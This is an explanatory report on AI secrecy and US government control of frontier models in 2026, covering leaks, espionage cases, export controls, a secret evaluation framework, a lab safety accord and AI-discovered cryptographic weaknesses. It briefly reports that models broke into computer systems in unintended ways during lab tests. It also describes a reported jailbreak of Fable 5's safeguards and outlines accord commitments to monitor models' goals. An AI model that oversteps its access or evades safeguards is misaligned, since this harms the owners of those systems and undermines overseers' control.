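The Google engineer whose indictment Aschenbrenner cites is Linwei Ding. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was founding an AI company in China, and he told investors he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Google did not discover the copying until around the time he resigned in December 2023, more than a year and a half after it began.

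The material Ding took is closer to usable instructions than anything in the press leaks, though it explains how to build and run a computer, not how to train a model on it. No one has shown that a rival gained from it. When the Justice Department announced the verdict, it did not allege that anyone had built the supercomputer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Ding had written in an application to a government program for skilled workers in Shanghai that he wanted to help China reach an international level of computing power, but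 Chhabria found this insufficient. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

The remaining counts carried up to ten years each. According to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing. Aschenbrenner thinks the threat of prison is one advantage the government has over companies in keeping secrets. Under ordinary trade-secret law, that threat was mild for Ding, even though a jury had convicted him of taking thousands of pages.

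In October the US government sanctioned five businesses connected to Ding. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists his startup, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in them. The sanctions may make investors more careful about where a founder's ideas come from, but they came almost three years after Ding left Google.

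*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and taken details of how the company designed its AI, but had not got into the systems that held the models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, about fifteen months before the public found out. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Nobody outside the company knows how useful the messages were or whether the hacker sold them. Aschenbrenner wrote a memo to the board arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He has said the company fired him partly because of the memo, but OpenAI denied that.

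### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026 and posted his reasons online. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his charge that the companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers carried on because they believed someone else would move faster if they stopped. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company.

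David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and he explained his decision in an essay for *The Atlantic*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argues that OpenAI finds problems by releasing products and fixing what goes wrong, which guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

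Both men offered an insider's judgment of the companies' plans. Much of the substance was already public or came out weeks later in Anthropic's filing to investors. Neither man revealed weights, a training method or an unknown model, so it is hard to see what a rival could have gained.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly agreed with Coxon and went further in one respect by writing, under his own name and while still in his job, that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Fortune (2026) notes that former employees had until then aimed most such criticism at OpenAI.

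### What employees sign

Nearly every technology company protects its trade secrets with confidentiality agreements, which forbid employees to reveal its private information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even if their criticism is true and already public, and does not protect trade secrets.

Until 2024 OpenAI put heavy pressure on people to sign both kinds when they left. In May of that year, Vox reported that the exit agreement banned departing staff from ever criticizing the company or even mentioning that the agreement existed, and that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause about shares and had not known about it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares.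 Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that covered risk-related concerns and to let employees raise those concerns openly, as long as the employees protected trade secrets. The next month, Anthropic admitted that it had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements and said it would stop.

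The reversal probably made resignations like Coxon's and Robinson's easier, but it did little to expose technical secrets, because the confidentiality agreements stayed in force. Even if companies enforce these agreements, they don't stop people from telling reporters what kind of model is coming. Reporters protect their sources, and a company that sues over a leak confirms the story was true. State and federal whistleblower laws mainly protect reports to officials, so an employee who goes to a newspaper still takes a personal risk.

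### What gets out, and what nobody would see

| Kind of secret | Known cases | How soon | Gain to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a capability | Q*, Claude Mythos | A month after staff first used Mythos | An early hint |
| Plans and scale | Mythos's release plan, GPT-4's size | Twelve days before the Mythos announcement | Small |
| Algorithmic secrets | GPT-4's layout, OpenAI's messages, Google's chip and data-center designs | Eleven months after GPT-4's training | Unproven |
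| Model weights | LLaMA, Mistral's old model, NovelAI | About a week for LLaMA | Large for hobbyists, small for leading labs |

These cases support the idea that news of a model's capabilities leaks easily and its weights rarely leak. Hundreds of people may know that a model exists, any of them can describe it in a sentence, and newspapers want the story. Few people understand a whole training method, and few readers would care about one. The weights are an enormous file that only a small number of employees can copy.

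But the public record is a poor guide to espionage. Unlike a source who talks to a reporter, a spy wants to keep the leak secret, and the victim may not notice it or may prefer to keep quiet. Ding copied files for almost a year without Google noticing, and OpenAI knew about its breach but told no one outside the company. These two cases are also unusual. Ding was, by the judge's account, a clumsy thief, and a competent intelligence service would make fewer mistakes. The OpenAI breach became public only because people who knew about it told a newspaper.

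A rough calculation shows why the absence of known thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose that one in four successful thefts of a leading model's weights became public within a few years. The chance of seeing no public case would then be 75% after one theft, about 42% after three (0.75³) and about 6% after ten. The true rate could be much lower, but at one in four, the absence of public cases makes ten thefts unlikely and is only weak evidence against one or two.

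A better reason to doubt that states have stolen many weights so far is that they had little need to. Until recently, a comparable open-weight model usually appeared within about half a year, and states could download it for free without risking a diplomatic scandal. Models also went out of date so quickly that a spy service would have had to keep stealing new ones. Training methods were always the more attractive target, and a thief can use them without leaving a copied model as evidence. Weights become more tempting when a lab has a model like Mythos, which is far better at finding software flaws than anything a foreign government can download.

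## How much control over AI models did the US government take in 2026?

In 2026, the US government intervened in the release of private AI models in ways it never had before, but it did not start a national AI project. On June 12, it barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, one of which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The ban lasted 18 days. That summer, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model and wrote confidential rules for testing new ones. Officials later learned of weaknesses in internet cryptography before the public did.

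### Before the ban

Defense contracts bring OpenBrain and the government closer in *AI 2027*, but in early 2026 a contract dispute divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also stopped defense contractors from using its models on government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

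Other companies were cooperating. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's CAISI evaluate new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). On June 2 Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a similar process for all developers. S&P Global (2026) reports that under the order, developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Participation was voluntary, and the order included a promise that the process would not become a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

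### The shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, a week after the order. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had extra safeguards to block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 was mostly for vetted organizations, as the German broadcaster DW reported.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, explains that the directive covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

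The letter did not explain the danger. Officials told Anthropic verbally that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and in a demonstration the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge how serious it was.

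The warning seems to have come from another company. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, had raised concerns with the White House. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, would neither confirm nor deny this at a House hearing in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment. He also said the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which normally review export licenses, did not have to approve a letter of this kind.

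Aschenbrenner expected Washington to act late and crudely. Its action in June was crude, but it came only three days after the release. In both scenarios the Defense Department and the White House lead the government's involvement, whereas in 2026 a single civilian department could take two of the world's best models offline within hours. Congress had no part in the decision, and members questioned Kessler about it only after the controls had ended.

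Officials tried to keep the reasons for the ban secret, though they could not have hidden the ban. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly sends private "is-informed" letters, which tell one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The government does not publish these letters, and most have gone to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The public may not notice when a chipmaker loses one foreign customer, but it will notice when a product with hundreds of millions of users is switched off. In the *AI 2027* scenario, *The New York Times* needed a whistleblower to reveal Agent-4, whereas Anthropic announced the June directive the same evening.

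### Did the government have the power?

The government had not published the letter, so Just Security's lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. They thought it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority over exports with both civilian and military uses. By June 30, the law firm Mayer Brown could describe the letter's two actual grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power in the 2018 act to place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

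An order about exports could apply to Anthropic's own office because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But Mayer Brown doubts that the law covers as much as the Commerce Department assumed. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item.

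Anthropic's customers also receive answers over the internet, not a copy of the model. Commerce issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user gets neither the technology nor the source code, and those opinions were still on its website. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

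The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, whereas the directive covered citizens of every country, including allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British citizens could not use the model after June 12. Mayer Brown objects mainly to the breadth of the ban. It thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

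Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls but did not give up its claim to this authority. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that applied to everyone.

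### Approved customers

The government began to relax the ban on June 26, two weeks after imposing it. In a second letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restrictions, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Organizations that run critical infrastructure regained Mythos 5, but Fable 5, the weaker public version, stayed off because the letter did not mention exemptions for it.

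In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can lose its foreign staff without much harm because AI already does most of the research. Anthropic could not have done so easily in June 2026. Even in August, Anthropic estimated that Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research and development, so people did most of it, and many of them were foreign. Commerce has not publicly explained why it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, but the exemption would make sense if officials decided that shutting these researchers out would hurt an American company more than it would hurt China. The AI critic Gary Marcus had warned that the ban would drive Chinese-born researchers home.

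OpenAI was in a similar position, though it had received no directive. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request became public after The Information obtained a memo Sam Altman had sent to his staff.

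OpenAI announced the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the next day. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. Associated Press' *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its partial release hours later, so that day both leading companies were selling their strongest cyber models only to organizations that officials had accepted. OpenAI gave the government the names of its partners. According to teiss, Altman wrote on X that safety testing was a good idea but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI made the model generally available in July.

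OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but it agreed while its main rival's models were offline by order of the same administration. Kessler later told Congress that his bureau could use its powers against companies that did not follow the voluntary process, so the threat was real even if nobody made it explicitly to OpenAI. The arrangement resembles the "soft nationalization" in *AI 2027*, where companies accept terms partly because they know what the President could do if they refused, although OpenAI gave up only a few weeks of sales and kept control of its model.

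On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter cited Anthropic's promises to find and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and assign research teams to work with them. It made Fable 5 available again on July 1.

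The government got early access to Anthropic's future models, which it had not secured by law, in return for lifting a ban that might not have survived in court. In May, it had obtained similar access from three other companies by agreement alone.

### Rules that the public cannot read

The government's most secretive act that summer was withholding its framework for evaluating AI models, which got less attention than the shutdown. Officials spent two months writing the details of the voluntary process that Trump had ordered on June 2. On August 4 the White House reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but refused to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Only companies that might take part would know how the government decided whether a model was safe to release.

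Some of the contents became public anyway. Fortune (2026) described reports that companies would hold a submitted model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who used it. Citing Axios, it added that "employees would be limited from accessing models". If this is accurate, a company could not freely use a model for its own research while officials were testing it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pulls far ahead by using unreleased models privately, so limiting staff access would slow the activity that worries Kokotajlo and his colleagues.

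The limit would have a large gap, though. The June order counts the review period back from a model's release, so a company that never meant to release a model would apparently have no reason to submit it. Anthropic's Model 2 may be one such model. A company could also use a model for months and submit it only when it wanted to sell it. Participation is voluntary and the rules are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether officials closed this gap.

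Fortune found that smaller companies developing open-weight models did not know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that had the government's approval. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The signatories supported reviewing frontier AI but wanted the government to develop its rules openly.

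This secrecy kept the public from seeing the standards for judging a model, but the largest companies, which had the most reason to want lenient standards, could read them. It did not protect weights or training methods. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to hide only the technology. The August framework came closer to the opposite, since the models it covered were commercial products that their makers would soon advertise.

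### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump was much more open in the fall. On September 29 he hosted AI executives at the White House and signed an order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The order does less than its name suggests. It makes "super intelligence" the government's official term for all AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*) and gives the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). This use of the term is unrelated to the much-smarter-than-human systems that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo write about.

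Six companies signed a separate document that day, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump posted the text and signatures on social media. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes what companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to do:

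- monitor what a model can do, and whether its goals match their own, during training as well as deployment
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from all these groups

The first commitment applies to unreleased models, since it starts during training. It also covers preventing models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently admitted that this had happened during tests. But the companies did not agree to tell the government about unreleased models, put staff through security clearances or restrict what employees may say. They agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may lead them to share more with one another.

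The outside audits would let more people see into the labs, and METR's review of Anthropic suggests that outside reviewers can find weaknesses missing from a company's public reports. In *AI 2027*, the world survives only in the ending where OpenBrain brings in outside experts. But under the accord, auditors report to the company's board, which does not have to publish their findings. The accord is also unenforceable. Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord, lawmakers might eventually turn its measures into law.

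On October 4 Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Clayton oversees the country's spy agencies, so the choice looks like a step toward the scenarios, but the other members suggest a broader purpose. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud, the director of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had publicly attacked Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

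Trump said the group would coordinate federal policy and consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Two weeks later, Gold (2026) found in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the group was concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* includes company leaders and decides whether to keep using a particular model, but Trump announced no such authority for Clayton's group. An intelligence director could also be doing unannounced work with the labs, so the public list of tasks is only weak evidence of how involved the spy agencies are.

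### Attacks that Anthropic published

Anthropic had already shown in July that its models could find flaws in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview developed with little human help. The first was on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that the US standards agency NIST was considering for wide use. HAWK is meant to resist quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature methods if anyone built a large enough one.

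HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that makes it easier to attack. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers would have to double the size of its keys to restore the security they had claimed.

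The other attack concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin is left. Mythos sped up the best earlier attack of its type on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack doesn't affect full AES, and even on seven rounds it is impractical because it requires the encrypted form of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

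Anthropic published papers on both attacks, working code for the first, and a record of Claude's reasoning when it found the key idea for the second. It had given HAWK's designers the result in June and sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners, but after that it held back very little about either attack. Publishing was easy to justify because no system in use depended on HAWK or on shortened AES.

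Each discovery cost about $100,000 in computing, a small sum for a company or an intelligence service. Mythos developed the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was right. Anthropic ended the post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate consequences for systems in use, and said that academics, companies and governments would have to answer together.

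### What it held back in December

By the fall this was no longer a hypothetical question. The news came out in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | Attacks on HAWK and shortened AES, in full | Anthropic |
| Days before December 2 | New results on lattices, the mathematics behind many quantum-resistant methods | Anthropic |
| December 2 | AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director |
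| By December 3 | Large technology companies supported a faster switch to new methods | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others |
| December 5 | Which companies had found the weaknesses, and that they had used unreleased models | Anthropic and OpenAI |

Rumors had circulated for days that an AI had broken a common encryption method, and Anthropic's paper on lattices seemed to explain them (Tangermann 2026, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*). But on December 2, the agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about other new findings, which affected some of the cryptography then protecting real systems (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the companies and said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

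The NSA separately told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant methods. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The new methods protect future messages but not those a spy has already copied, so every month of delay adds to the data that adversaries might one day be able to read.

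In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had found the weaknesses separately and reported them promptly to the government. The companies worked closely with officials on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the flaws were in the mathematics itself, did not affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards, and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The remedy is to move to the NIST standards, which replace older methods of exchanging keys and signing messages, so the flaws are probably in the older public-key methods, the family that GCHQ discovered first and kept secret.

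People who find a software flaw usually tell the company that makes the program, wait for a repair and then publish. An update to one program cannot fix a flaw in the underlying mathematics. Every organization that uses the method has to replace it, which takes some of them years, and anyone who learned the details in the meantime could attack those that had not finished. That is a much stronger reason for secrecy than protecting a commercial lead.

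The companies had probably known for weeks or months before the agencies' announcement. On July 28 Anthropic wrote that the attacks on HAWK and AES were the strongest it had found so far, so it presumably found the more serious weakness after that. If so, its researchers and the officials they told kept it secret for at most about four months. OpenAI's discovery is harder to date, because the companies say only that the discoveries came "in recent months".

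They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and strengthened the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop those models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Aschenbrenner wanted labs to adopt this kind of compartmentalization, and two commercial companies started it themselves. The joint statement does not mention classification or security clearances.

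The government was also more open than the scenarios might lead a reader to expect. The NSA breaks foreign codes, so a secret weakness in a widely used method would be valuable to it. In *AI 2027*, officials who learn what Agent-2 can do help keep it secret. In December, by contrast, officials warned the public about a dangerous new capability before the companies did, and urged everyone to adopt methods it could not break. Outsiders can't rule out that the agency also used the weaknesses while they were secret, but it gave up much of their value by encouraging its targets to switch.

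Other countries also learned from the warning that the weaknesses exist and that an AI model can find them, which may be enough to justify a search. Two companies had already found the weaknesses independently, and the July attacks suggest that the computing may not cost much for anyone who has a good enough model. Anthropic and OpenAI noted in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. The two companies plan to finish replacing the methods in their own systems in the first half of 2027. They will probably finish in time, because the best open-weight models trail the public frontier by about half a year and the models that found the weaknesses were ahead of that frontier. Many banks, hospitals and government offices will take longer.

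## When could real secrecy return?

Anthropic and OpenAI worked out with officials what to disclose about the cryptographic weaknesses, but no classification rule required them to. US classification normally covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and the companies had made these discoveries themselves. A government that wanted more secrecy than the companies offered would have to rely on contracts or a few narrower laws. It would also need conditions in which a secret could last, which are very different for a single discovery than for a whole national project.

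### What the government can classify

The basic rules come from an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009. Under the text in the Obama White House's *21st Century Government*, an official may classify information only if four things are true:

- the official has the authority to classify
- the government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had someone else produce it
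- it belongs to one of eight categories, which include cryptology and scientific or technological matters related to national security
- the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause

A method for training a much better model could easily fall into one of the categories, and an official could probably describe the damage if China learned it. The obstacle to classifying the method is that the lab would own it. An agency could classify its own report on a lab's unreleased model, but the lab could still describe the model to anyone.

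The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They cannot classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security either. Officials normally set classification to expire within ten years, or within 25 if the information is especially sensitive. These limits would make little practical difference for a training method that rivals might match within months.

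Classification rules apply to companies through their government work. If a contractor produces something that seems to need classifying, it must protect the material and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. A president could rewrite the executive order on classification without Congress, but a claim to control research that a company funded and did alone would almost certainly end up in court.

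### Information that is secret from birth

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about them is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public sources. The government classified his work. It has seldom classified private companies' work in this way, though a former head of the Energy Department's classification office told the Federation of American Scientists that he recalled a case from the early 1970s involving laser fusion technology from KMS Fusion.

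The best-known test came in 1979. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and worked out how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish his article. The government admitted that the individual facts were public but argued that the danger lay in putting them together for the first time. A federal judge agreed, with some reluctance, and blocked publication. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

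This law already applies to AI in one narrow respect. If a chatbot explained how to build a nuclear weapon, Zhang and Henderson think its developer could be liable even if the model had pieced the answer together from public sources. They also think an open-weight model might itself be "born secret" if anyone could extract such information from it, because its developer can't filter the output of other people's copies. But the law does not cover training methods, however powerful the resulting models. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI to make those methods secret from the moment they are developed.

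Such a law would face a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that enforcing it would be a "classic prior restraint", a government order that blocks publication. Courts presume that these orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its burden of justifying a ban. Mark and Scher take from that case the test that a ban is allowed only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 the government could point to Hiroshima, but AI had caused nothing comparable when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025.

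A working attack on the encryption that banks use might pass that test today, since criminals could use it immediately. A better way to train a model probably would not, because the harm would come later and depend on what someone did with the model.

Free-speech law could also make it harder for the government to keep AI research secret. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. The government would therefore find it easier to restrict publication of the weights, which labs already guard closely, than of ideas that a researcher can explain in conversation. Commercial research may get less protection than academic research, however, and no court has ruled on either question for AI.

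### Patents, production orders and contracts

The Invention Secrecy Act covers private discoveries, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, defense agencies can inspect applications, including those in which the government has no stake, and have the patent office keep an invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it annually. During a war or national emergency, the order continues until some months after the war or emergency ends. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and ask for compensation, but anyone who publishes despite the order can lose the patent and any claim to compensation.

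According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies imposed 356 new ones that year, almost three times as many as the year before. None of the new orders was a "John Doe" order, the kind imposed on private inventors who had no government support, and there had been at most 29 of those in any of the previous four years. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought that John Doe orders might be open to a free-speech challenge but knew of no inventor who had brought one. An AI lab can avoid the system by not filing for a patent, and it normally wouldn't file for one on a method it wanted to hide from rivals.

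In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President uses the Defense Production Act to merge the American labs. The act lets the government make companies accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders, and direct how scarce materials and facilities are used. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests and how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The act doesn't let the government classify a company's research, and it expressly excludes employment contracts. The government could use it to obtain computing power, but the researchers would be free to resign.

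Contracts are the simplest way to bring back secrecy, because a company that wants the work agrees to the secrecy. In May 2026 eight leading AI companies agreed to put their technology on the Defense Department's classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The government has also pushed the Energy Department's National Laboratories, including nuclear weapons labs such as Los Alamos, to collaborate with frontier labs. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes that these partnerships could strengthen defense research but also make theft more damaging to the country.

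Staff who work on such contracts need clearances, and they must keep the secrets even after they leave. California law lets a cleared researcher join a competitor the next day. But if that researcher passed on classified information, prosecutors could use the espionage laws instead of the trade-secret laws under which Linwei Ding received less than a year in prison. Mark and Scher point out that prosecutors often choose not to bring charges even then, because a trial can expose more secrets than the original leak.

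### Three forms of secrecy

"A secret AI project" could mean a company that is mostly open but withholds a dangerous finding or model. It could also mean a team doing classified work inside a company that otherwise sells to the public. The form closest to the Manhattan Project is a national project in which the government merges the leading labs under its own direction. Each form needs different conditions to get started and to last.

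| Condition | Withheld finding | Cleared team | Merged national project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening event or proven theft | The finding is frightening enough | Helpful | Almost certainly necessary |
| Long lead over rivals | Long enough to repair the damage | Not needed to hide military uses | Necessary, probably for years |
| Small core staff | Often a handful of people | Easy to arrange | Hundreds of researchers, plus many others |
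| Money that does not depend on sales | Little needed | The contract pays | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Restraint by rivals | For months | Hardly any | From China as well as American companies |

AI companies already **withhold findings**. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, Forrest (2026) called Anthropic's decision in April to keep Mythos Preview from the general public a first and a wake-up call for many in government, although OpenAI had temporarily held back GPT-2 in 2019. A company needs no clearance or new law to withhold something, and it loses little money if its other products stay on sale.

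The main risk to this secrecy is that someone else finds the same cryptographic flaws. A Chinese company that did so would have no obligation to consult the NSA before publishing. But the secret only has to last until banks and governments have replaced the vulnerable methods, so everyone involved knows when they can talk.

Companies can also withhold information about their models from the government. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without facing the export controls that took Mythos 5 offline. The institute wants disclosure rules to cover any model that matches or exceeds its company's best on the government's classified tests, at every stage of development. Officials would then learn more about secret models, but the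 public would not.

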